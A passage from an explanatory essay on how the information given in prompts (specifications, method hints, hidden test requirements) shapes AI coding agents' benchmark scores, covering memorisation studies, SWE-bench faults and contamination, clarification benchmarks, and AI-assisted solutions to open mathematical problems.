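Altering the task tests recall more directly because the familiar program gives wrong answers. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues asked models to work in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and found that scores fell. *EvoEval* (2024) used a language model to turn HumanEval problems into new ones, and scores fell there too. Some of the new problems were harder by design, so the drop can't all be attributed to recall.

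Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to alter tasks without changing their difficulty in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*. They used GPT-5 to change one element of the logic in each reference solution and then write a matching task description that stayed close to the original. The tasks came from BigCodeBench and from MBPP+, a set of 378 simpler Python exercises. Four experienced programmers reviewed every altered task and judged 91% of the MBPP+ tasks and 79% of the BigCodeBench tasks to be about as hard as before. The rest were split almost evenly between harder and easier.

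The experiment also has the comparison that many others lack. GPT-5 reworded every original description without changing the task, so any effect of its writing style should appear in both sets. The measure is the relative drop in accuracy:

$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy on the new version}}{\text{accuracy on the original}}$$

A fall from 50% to 27%, for instance, is a relative drop of 0.46. Any rise counts as zero.

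| Average relative drop | Task reworded | Task altered |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 0.000 | 0.118 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.054 | 0.459 |

Changing the wording had little effect, while a small change to the logic had a large one on BigCodeBench. This is much stronger evidence than the synonym study, and the programmers' judgements make it unlikely that difficulty explains most of the drop. However, the reworded tasks kept their original tests, while the altered tasks needed new tests, some of which may check for details that the new description leaves out. This is a real concern because BigCodeBench already has many faulty tasks.

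A drop doesn't show whether the model repeated the old solution, so Zhang and colleagues multiply it by the average similarity between the model's new program and the original solution. They note that a high result doesn't prove that the task was in the training data. Similarity is also a weak sign of recall here, because the correct new program differs from the old one in only one element. A model that understood the change but made a mistake would also write a program similar to the original. Running each failed program on the original tests would be more informative, since a program that passes them has solved the old task, as Codex often did with the altered numpy-100 exercises.

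Training can make this kind of failure more common. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on BigCodeBench solutions, its accuracy on separate test tasks rose only from 25.88% to 27.63%, or four more tasks out of 228, while its score on their combined measure more than doubled, from 0.072 to 0.182. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for writing programs that worked, gave similar accuracy (26.75%) but a score of only 0.080. The model hadn't seen the test tasks in either case, so it can't have memorised their solutions. It may instead have learned general patterns and applied them too readily.

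### Familiar tasks in rare languages

Another approach keeps the task and changes the programming language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) used 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or checking for balanced brackets. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. Models then had to write the same programs in five languages invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Programs in Shakespeare look like the script of a play. GitHub has about 685,000 projects labelled as Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

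The prompts included documentation for each language, but no model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of the five languages. Three solved examples raised scores by an average of only 0.8 points. Sharma and Chopra see this as a failure to generalise beyond familiar languages. But the languages are also difficult by design, and a person who knew the right algorithm could easily make a mistake in Brainfuck. Many of the failed Brainfuck programs ran but gave wrong results, often because the model had identified the algorithm but tracked its position in memory incorrectly.

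The benchmark's website, EsoLang-Bench, reports somewhat better results for agents that could run their programs. Codex (here OpenAI's coding agent) reached 13.8% on Brainfuck. By June 2026, some agents scored far higher. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents the same problems in four of the languages. Each agent could run programs as often as it liked and submit up to three answers per problem to the hidden tests. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 99.7% of the problems. Without an agent's tools, the same model had scored at most 11.2% in any of these languages. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, while Kimi K2.5 solved only 11.3%.

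The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate code in the rare language Brainfuck instead of writing it by hand. This let them use named variables and reusable functions rather than tracking every memory cell. For one problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose output was 24,500 characters long and passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues banned this approach, Opus's Brainfuck score fell from 64 of 80 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4's fell from 79 to 29.

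The low scores without tools were therefore poor evidence that these models couldn't solve familiar problems in an unfamiliar language. The models got their high scores by turning most of the work back into Python, so those scores don't show that they can reason fluently in Brainfuck. Finding that approach is still an achievement, because the prompt didn't suggest it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether weaker agents only needed to be told the method. In one version of the prompt, they told the agents to write a generator, build reusable parts and test the results before submitting. In another, they also supplied a small library of working helper code, without solutions to any of the problems.

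| Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 | No hint | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |

The written advice is a method hint that describes the approach that worked for the strongest agents, but it had almost no effect. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could solve most of the problems once they had the helper code, so their main difficulty was writing that code, not thinking of the approach. Haiku failed even with the code. As in the Tower of Hanoi tests, the hint gain can be near zero because a model has trouble carrying out the method.

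## Research code and software repositories: how much agents are told

A contest problem fits on a page, and an editorial can explain its whole solution. Work on a large software project or a research program can take a person hours or days, and no prompt could state every detail that matters. An agent has to find much of this information itself by reading files and running code. It may fail because it doesn't find a workable method, or because it can't carry the method out over dozens of edits and test runs. Even if it does both well, it may fail because the hidden tests require something that neither the prompt nor the project's files mention.

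### Hints for a training race

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train GPT-2, a small language model, as quickly as possible. All contestants use a machine with eight H100 graphics processors, and the clock stops when the model's prediction error on a fixed set of text falls to a target value. Between June 2024 and May 2025, a series of records cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3, and the code for each record is public.

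Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of these improvements into tasks. The agent receives the program that set one record and has to make it as fast as the next one. Its score is the share of the speed-up that it recovers:

$$\frac{t_{\text{old}}-t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}}-t_{\text{new}}}$$

If the old record took 10 minutes, the new one took 8 and the agent's program takes 9, the score is 50%.

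The agent gets either no hint or a description of the change that led to the next record. The description can be pseudocode, ordinary text, a short paper or a combination of these. Four models from early 2025 tried every task with each of five search methods, which differ in how the agent builds on its earlier attempts. The table shows averages over the five methods.

| Share of the speed-up recovered | Pseudocode | Text | Short paper | All three |
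|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41% | 20% | 16% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 7% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 16% | 18% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 9% | 18% | 23% |

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up. The best result was 46%, from o3-mini with all three hints and one of the search methods. Even with a full description of the change, agents missed more than half of the speed-up, so finding the idea can't have been the only difficulty.

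The form of the hint also mattered. For o3-mini, a text description worked only half as well as pseudocode for the same change. Pseudocode is closer to a finished program, so it leaves less to implement. Adding the text or the paper to the pseudocode usually lowered o3-mini's score, but it raised R1's. R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Without a hint, it often left the program unchanged. Zhao and colleagues suspect that when given a hint, it attempted the complicated changes described and introduced bugs.

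One record relies on FlexAttention, a module released in August 2024, possibly too late to be in the models' training data. Adding its documentation, with examples, to the prompt lowered the recovered share from 10% to 6% for o3-mini and from 9% to 7% for R1. As in the experiments with unfamiliar libraries, providing the right information wasn't enough.

In another experiment, o3-mini had to build on its own programs instead of starting each task from a human record. With all three hints at every step, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human program, it had recovered about 60% of the second. The hints described the same improvements in both cases, so its own earlier code was probably harder to improve. Tests that always start from clean human code don't reveal this problem.

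All four models are much less capable than those of late 2026. Newer models may also have been trained on the published records, so a high score without hints would no longer be evidence that a model had found the improvements itself.

### Scientific background

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested models on scientific programming with and without background knowledge in the prompt. Its 80 problems come from research in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) describes them as requiring the model to complete a derivation, choose a suitable numerical method and implement it accurately.

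When scientific background improves a model's results, the gain can come from both specification and method hints, as it did with BIRD's notes. For example, the formula that defines a physical system's energy is specification, while advice about which numerical scheme stays accurate is a method hint.

Even the version without background contains hints. SciCode splits each problem into smaller ones that build on each other, which shows the model how to organise the work. A researcher who starts from the overall question has to work out that breakdown first.

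Low scores on the original benchmark are also hard to interpret because, according to *SciCode-Verified*, defects in the tasks made models look less capable than they were. If a faulty task rejects correct programs, giving the model background knowledge or a better method won't raise its score.

### Expert strategies for faster software

Speeding up existing software better tests whether an agent can find a method itself, because the program already works and the agent has to discover what makes it slow. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) collects 102 cases in which an expert made a real project faster. Most come from the Python libraries NumPy and pandas. The agent gets the code as it was before the expert's change, along with a script to speed up. It succeeds if the results stay correct and its version runs at least 95% as fast as the expert's.

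Epoch AI's *GSO* page reproduces the prompt, which instructs the agent to explore the code, time the script, edit the code and measure again. The prompt doesn't name an optimisation or specify how large a speed-up counts as success.

None of the six models that Shetty and colleagues tested reached a 5% success rate in a single attempt. Claude 4 kept the code correct in about 70% of attempts, so it usually failed because its changes didn't save enough time.

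To test whether a better plan would help, the researchers showed o4-mini the expert's change and had it describe the strategy and the places to edit. They added these descriptions to the prompts of o4-mini agents, whose success rate with one attempt rose from under 4% to only 5.7%. The descriptions were generous method hints because they also told the agents where to look, so the small gain suggests that o4-mini mostly had trouble making the changes.

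The results by language fit this explanation. With ten attempts per task, o4-mini solved 21.4% of the tasks that needed only Python, but 4% of those that involved lower-level languages such as C. In one NumPy task, it looked through the relevant C files and then tried to override the slow function from Python, which left the bottleneck in place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried a low-level change to an image library, but its code accessed memory incorrectly and crashed.

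Agents sometimes found the better method themselves. In one task, which was to speed up counting the frames in a TIFF file, the old code loaded each frame in turn, and the expert had only added a simple check. Shetty and colleagues report that o4-mini instead followed the file's internal pointers from one frame to the next without decompressing the images, which made the count about 4.2 times faster.

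Newer models do far better without being given a plan. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page lists scores of 44% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40% for GPT-5.5, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The newer models must be finding many of the optimisations as well as implementing them. The o4-mini experiment doesn't show how much an expert's strategy would help them, since they may fail for different reasons.

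However, small differences between GSO scores mean little. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran the experts' changes three times on each of four types of machine. The expert's version was faster than the original in every run for 91 of the 102 tasks, but it met the benchmark's speed-up threshold in every run for only 39. An agent can therefore find the right method and implement it correctly, yet pass or fail depending on the machine.

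### From a bug report to a hidden test

Most research on software agents uses tasks from public projects on GitHub, where people report bugs and request features in posts called issues, and developers propose changes to the code in pull requests. *SWE-bench* (2023) pairs resolved issues from 12 Python projects with the pull requests that fixed them. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's files as they were before the fix. On average, the original fix changes 32.8 lines in 1.7 files.

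Two kinds of hidden test determine whether the agent has succeeded. Some fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Others pass before and after the fix, and check that the agent's change hasn't broken anything else.

An issue can leave out something the tests check because a user writes it before anyone has decided how to fix the problem. Developers may then settle the details in a discussion, choosing names for new functions or deciding to fix a related bug at the same time. Whoever writes the fix usually writes tests for that particular fix, so the tests can depend on decisions made after the issue was written.

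*SWE-bench* presents the freedom to depart from the original solution as one of its strengths. But a different solution passes only if the tests don't depend on details of the original.

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes OpenAI's attempt to remove the unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task, and kept 500. Those 500 tasks became the standard version of the benchmark, and by early 2026 the best score on them was 80.9%. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on this version because of faulty tests and contamination.

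OpenAI's engineers had examined 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

The task whose tests import `get_annotation` illustrates the most common fault. OpenAI's example of the second kind is a task from SymPy, the algebra library that Codex had used. The original pull request fixed three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

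About 82 of the 138 tasks had serious faults, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every task except these would score about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, which left little room for fair improvement. The number of faulty tasks may be higher, because the audit covered only tasks that were difficult for o3.

### A remembered fix

An incomplete prompt can also favor a model that has already seen the answer. Suppose two models can each repair a certain bug 80% of the time, but the tests also require a parameter name that the issue doesn't mention. If one model has never seen the fix, it might guess the name 5% of the time and so pass in 4% of attempts, while a model that remembers the name passes in 80%. Adding the name to the prompt would bring both to 80%, because the difference between their original scores comes entirely from recall.

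OpenAI found a task from Django, a framework for building websites, whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which would add about 6 percentage points to a score on a benchmark of 500 tasks.

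GPT-5.2 knew a parameter's name from Django's release notes but still had to write the code, which is different from having memorised the fix. OpenAI also found that models could repeat whole fixes. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a Django bug report and the exact change that had fixed it. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another project's code word for word.

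These examples show that the models had seen some solutions, but not how much their scores depend on having seen them. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this by disguising the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, changed the order of definitions, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. In Django, for example, `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`. Their software translated the agent's edits back before running the original tests.

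The disguise lowered pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 points across the tested models, which included GPT-5.1. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change. Agents also took more steps, and they spent more than 80% of the extra steps exploring the project. On tasks that appeared after the models' release, the same disguise made agents take more steps but didn't lower their scores.

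This comparison is better than most that rename things in short programs, because it includes tasks whose fixes the models can't have seen. If the disguise only made code harder to understand, scores on these newer tasks should have fallen too. The newer tasks could still differ in other ways, such as depending less on finding the right file. A familiar name can also legitimately help a programmer, so memorised fixes don't account for all the lost points.

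### Adding what the tests require

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, tries to solve the problem by adding the missing details to the prompt. It contains 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of the tasks are public. The original solutions are much larger than those in SWE-bench, averaging 107.4 lines across 4.1 files.

Each prompt has a problem statement, a list of requirements written by people, and, where necessary, the names and inputs of new functions. One task comes from Open Library, a website that aims to have a page for every book. The problem statement is a request to use Google Books as a backup source of information about books. Under the requirements, the new function must be named `stage_from_google_books`, and the program must log a warning and skip a book if Google Books returns more than one match.

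Deng and colleagues ran two models with and without the added details:

| | Full prompt | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Both models lost about two thirds of their successes. Deng and colleagues attribute this to tests that reject valid solutions, as in the `get_annotation` task. If they are right, the large drop is weak evidence about the models' ability to find a method.

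The added details also hint at the method, although Deng and colleagues write that the requirements never give away the solution. One requirement in the Open Library task is that a named script must use `stage_bookworm_metadata` instead of its old code for querying Amazon. The agent therefore learns where to work and which existing function to call. Unless the tests check for that call, a program could be correct without it, so the requirement is partly a method hint.

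*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit that used Claude to analyse 100 randomly chosen tasks, reports that the requirements often include details of the original solution that the tests don't check. If the audit is right, the 17.5 points that GPT-5 lost reflect both unstated requirements and missing hints about the solution. Separating the two effects would require a middle version with only the details that the tests check.

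The audit also found a task that a more specific prompt would not fix. The project had an operator for "is not one of" that mistakenly worked like "is one of", and the tests contained the same mistake, so an agent that followed the description correctly would fail.

After abandoning SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task in which the prompt specifies a single space but the hidden test requires two.

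The best score on the public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. According to the automated review, about 30 of the 200 broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete solutions can pass, and the other 170 have faults that should make many correct solutions fail. A model that failed all 170 and solved everything else would score about 77%. The best model must therefore have passed some of the 170, because it was lucky, it recalled the solutions or the review was too strict. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, although less than in the older benchmark.

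### Issues rewritten as short requests

People who use coding agents rarely write a full bug report. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 opening requests from real sessions with agents. In 88% of them, the user described only the bug or the desired feature, sometimes with minor details such as a link. Only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were that sparse.

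*Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025) had already rewritten benchmark issues in the style of real requests. Kim and colleagues point out that it changed several properties of each issue at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused any change in the results. They therefore separated the content of 381 issues into categories and varied content and writing style independently, while keeping the original tests.

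All seven models tested solved fewer tasks when given realistic requests. The average drop was 6.4 points, with a drop of 9.1 for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features. The agents mostly took a few more steps, but the extra searching didn't make up for the missing information.

Kim and colleagues then tested four of the models on bug reports, removing one kind of information after another. Each row of the table gives the average effect of removing that kind of information when the kinds in the rows above it have already been removed.

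| Information removed from bug reports | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| Additional details, environment and steps to reproduce the bug | −1.8 points |
| What the program should do instead | −8.0 points |

The description of the desired behaviour therefore helped more than four times as much as all the other details together. For example, a user may report that a program crashes on an empty list without saying whether it should return zero, return nothing or show an error message. Any of the three would stop the crash, but the tests may accept only one, so the missing description is part of the specification.

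For feature requests, stating the reason for wanting the feature was worth an average of 3.4 points. A reason can narrow down what the user wants without naming a method. Rewriting complete issues in a casual style had no significant effect on any of the four models. Lucchetti and colleagues similarly found that missing information mattered more than unusual wording in students' prompts.

The experiment shows the value of a clear specification but not the value of being told the method, because it has no separate category for suggested fixes, which GitHub issues sometimes contain. Not all of the realistic requests were very short. They averaged 1,417 characters because the rewriting kept technical content such as code and error messages. The experiment also didn't include the strongest models of 2026, which may be better at working out the intended behaviour from the surrounding code.

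### Agents that can ask questions

A programmer who receives a vague request can ask what the person wants. Most benchmarks don't allow this, so an agent has to guess. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) compares three settings on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

| Setting | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Full | The complete issue |
| Hidden | A summary of the issue |
| Interaction | The summary, and a simulated user to question |

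A language model plays the user and has the complete issue. The agents asked this simulated user questions only when the prompt told them to, so an agent can fail under a vague prompt even if it would have asked a good question if told to ask.

The simulated user also knows which files need changes and tells the agent where they are if asked. An agent can therefore do better in the Interaction setting than in Hidden either because it learned a requirement or because it learned where to work. The complete issue doesn't necessarily give those locations, so an agent could do better in Interaction than in Full.

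Recent benchmarks extend this approach. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) turns 75 fully specified tasks into longer sessions in which a simulated user introduces the work. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares fully specified tasks with six kinds of incomplete version and records when the agent asks for clarification. The runs on complete prompts serve as a baseline, because an agent that asks as many questions about complete prompts as about incomplete ones hasn't recognised that something is missing. *AM-Bench* also notes that waiting for a necessary answer can be the right decision, even though it leaves the task unfinished. An ordinary pass-or-fail score would count this as a failure.

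Asking about everything isn't a good solution either, because questions take up the user's time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains models to ask more useful questions about software tasks, partly to reduce this burden. Results from *RealSWE* suggest that, for a bug, it is usually best to ask what the program should do instead.

### Telling the failures apart

To find where agents went wrong, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the records of failed attempts at SWE-Bench Pro. The agents had received all the added requirements. In 380 of its own 541 failures, GPT-5 never submitted a solution, and the main problem was its use of tools, such as the commands for searching and editing files. Claude Opus 4.1 submitted a solution in most of its failed attempts, and the most common problem was that the solution was wrong.

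Most of GPT-5's failures therefore came from carrying out the work. The limits of 50 turns and $2 per attempt probably contributed. The "wrong solution" category is less informative, because it includes both bad methods and good methods carried out with mistakes. A model also classified the failures using only the last 20 turns of each attempt, so it could have missed an early mistake that led to later ones.

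*SWE-Clar* (2026) separates misunderstood requirements from bad code. Agents such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have to build new software for a simulated client whose first description is incomplete. After questioning the client, they are scored on how well they answer questions about the requirements and on whether their software passes the tests. An agent that describes a requirement correctly but fails the test for it understood the task and failed to implement it, while one that also gets the answer wrong has a misunderstanding that better programming wouldn't have fixed.

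This still doesn't show whether the agent failed to find a method. An experimenter could separate all three causes by running the same agent on the same tasks with three prompts: the original issue, the issue plus every requirement that the tests check, and the complete specification plus an expert's strategy. Suppose the success rates are 30%, 50% and 60%. The first rise of 20 points would come from adding the missing requirements, and the next 10 points would be the hint gain. The remaining 40% would mostly be failures to carry out the strategy, provided that the tests are sound and the strategy leaves out nothing important.

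SWE-Bench Pro comes close to the first comparison and the GSO experiment to the second, but the two used different tasks and models. The tasks would also have to be newer than the model's training data. Otherwise, a model could reproduce the original fix from its training data even with the shortest prompt, and leaving out the requirements or the method would appear to matter less than it does.

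## Problems for which no method was known

In a repository task, a model may reproduce the fix from its training data even when the prompt leaves it out. Open problems mostly rule this out, because neither a prompt nor training text can contain a complete solution that nobody has found. If a model solves an open problem, it must have found at least part of the method itself.

This reasoning holds only if the problem is really unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that GPT-5 had only found published papers that Bloom didn't know about. The literature search was useful, but other people had devised the methods in those papers.

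People can also supply part of a method for an open problem, such as a promising approach or a partial result. Even asking a model to prove a conjecture, rather than to prove or disprove it, indicates which answer to aim for. So it matters how much people contributed in each case.

### People write most of the program

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), left the model only a small part of the work. One of its problems is to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, three points wide in each direction, so that no three of them lie on a line. (Lines can wrap around the edges of the grid.) In simplified form, the program looked like this:

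```python
def build_set(points):
    chosen = []
    for p in sorted(points, key=priority, reverse=True):
        if not makes_line(p, chosen):
            chosen.append(p)
    return chosen

def priority(p):
    return 0
```

People wrote everything except the body of `priority`, the function that decides the order in which the program considers the points. The model rewrote that function repeatedly, a separate program measured the size of each resulting set, and the best versions of the function went back into the prompt as examples. After roughly a million attempts per run, FunSearch found a set of 512 points. The previous record was 496.

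The researchers had already chosen the outline of the method, which is to go through the points in some order and keep each one that fits. But the ordering rule was new, so nobody could have put it in the prompt. On a related problem, the researchers read one of the evolved programs, noticed a symmetry in its output and restricted later searches to symmetric solutions. This restriction was a method hint, but the idea for it came from the model's own program.

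AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025) can rewrite much larger programs, up to whole files. A person still supplies the scoring program and marks which parts of the code may change. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. The researchers gave it a standard program that searches for such procedures by numerical optimisation, and AlphaEvolve improved the search.

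In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and report that good expert advice in the prompt almost always led to significantly better results. They don't give success rates with and without the advice, so the hint gain can't be calculated. But the finding suggests that a system that can find new methods may still benefit from being told where to look.

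### A mathematician steers the search

In other cases people wrote no code but guided the model through a conversation. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician who works on optimisation, used GPT-5 to settle an open question about whether a popular way of speeding up optimisation always converges to an answer. OpenAI describes three evenings of work in which Ryu kept track of which ideas had failed and which seemed promising. On the third evening, the model produced a step that "looked different" and led to the proof. Ryu had chosen which ideas to pursue and recognised that this one was good.

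The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, also began with human guidance. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it in November 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A computer has checked every step, so the proof is correct. But the check can't establish how much of the method came from Alpöge, and a model that finishes a proof from a good starting point might not have found that starting point itself.

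Guidance can be much lighter than this. First Proof is a set of research problems whose authors had already solved them. OpenAI explains in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, and that people picked the best attempts. Telling a model which of its own ideas to return to is still a method hint, because it may keep the model from abandoning a good approach.

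Encouragement gives the model even less information about how to solve a problem. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a statement about networks that had been open for more than fifty years. According to *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026), all it took was telling the model not to give up. That instruction names no technique, but it suggests that more effort is worthwhile, which can matter when the model would otherwise report that the problem is open and stop.

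### One prompt per problem

OpenAI's releases in the second half of 2026 are the best evidence that models can find methods with very little help. The first, reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, covered ten long-standing problems. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called the results extraordinarily impressive and pointed out that models were proving difficult statements as well as finding counterexamples. Gowers also reasoned that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would already have produced more of a flood of results.

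Two months later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

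*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. Computer-checked proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so a model that was only good at finding counterexamples couldn't have produced most of them.

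A single prompt can still contain a hint, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so nobody outside the company can check the others. However, hidden hints are an unlikely explanation for hundreds of solutions, because to write them OpenAI would have needed experts in most areas of mathematics who could pick a workable approach to problems on which their whole field was stuck. One major result, the proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they might have been, did not come from the standard procedure, so the three-hour average is weak evidence about it.

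Some of the proofs also look very different from anything a model could have produced by filling in a template. One settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns optimisation problems that are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years. In messages quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", where a code is a way of rewriting data so that errors are easy to detect. The code was neither of the two she might have expected, and she still suspects that a more natural proof exists.

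Other results build more directly on known parts. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. This is normal in research, and combining two methods that experts had failed to combine still counts as finding a method. But it means that a model can reach a solution nobody had without starting from nothing.

A result that OpenAI hadn't noticed is the clearest evidence about what a prompt left out. In November, OpenAI's model wrote a paper on how quickly the time needed to multiply two matrices grows with their size. Along the way, it proved a new lower bound on the size of the circuits needed to decide whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that this bound settled a separate problem from the 1970s, and that two outside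 mathematicians pointed this out after publication. If OpenAI's staff didn't know about the result, they can hardly have suggested it in the prompt.

### New algorithms

Several of the results are algorithms, which brings them closer to programming. The October release includes ways to compute a Fourier transform and to multiply large integers in less than n log n time, which had been the barrier since the 1960s. The improvement is tiny. Aaronson gives the new time as roughly n times log n raised to the power 0.9999999999999, and doesn't expect anyone to deploy the Fourier algorithm soon. The model found a method and proved that it works, but didn't have to produce a practical program.

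The algorithm for linear programming, released in November, is a bigger advance. Linear programming means finding the best value of a quantity, such as a factory's profit, when the quantity and the limits on it are linear. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, researchers already had algorithms whose running time is polynomial, which means it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. But the number of arithmetic operations in those algorithms also grows with the number of digits in the input. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the bound on the number of operations doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Huiberts describes finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

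OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the prompt. It can't have contained the finished algorithm, because nobody had one, but it could have contained anything from a bare statement of the problem to a detailed plan for solving it. The model's success would show very different abilities in these two cases. For a paper from the same batch, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the company did not disclose the request, the computing time or the amount of human steering.

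### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

In September 2026, a public dispute arose over where a method had come from. OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Their proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster objected, saying that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool, but the company says that the prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

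The two sides disagree about whether the method reached the agents from outside. It could have done so in at least two ways. A person who had heard of it could have put it in the instructions, or the model could have learned it from someone's data. The proof would be equally correct in either case, so checking it can't settle the disagreement. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, points to the human research that came before the 88 hours and asks what should count as an AI discovery.

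Even a rumour about which approach worked matters when measuring whether a model can find a method itself. Suppose experts consider 16 approaches equally promising, and someone hears which one worked. Telling the agents gives them 4 bits of information. This can happen without anyone seeing a manuscript, so OpenAI's denial that it saw the work doesn't rule out every version of Buckmaster's complaint. The complaint is still unconfirmed, because OpenAI may have arrived at the approach independently, as often happens when several groups work on the same problem.

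The public accounts don't establish who is right. Dated copies of the instructions and the agents' early work would show whether the method was there at the start or appeared during the search. If Buckmaster is right, the agents mainly carried a known approach through to a complete proof. That would still be remarkable, but closer to a model succeeding with an editorial than without one.

### From open problems to ordinary programs

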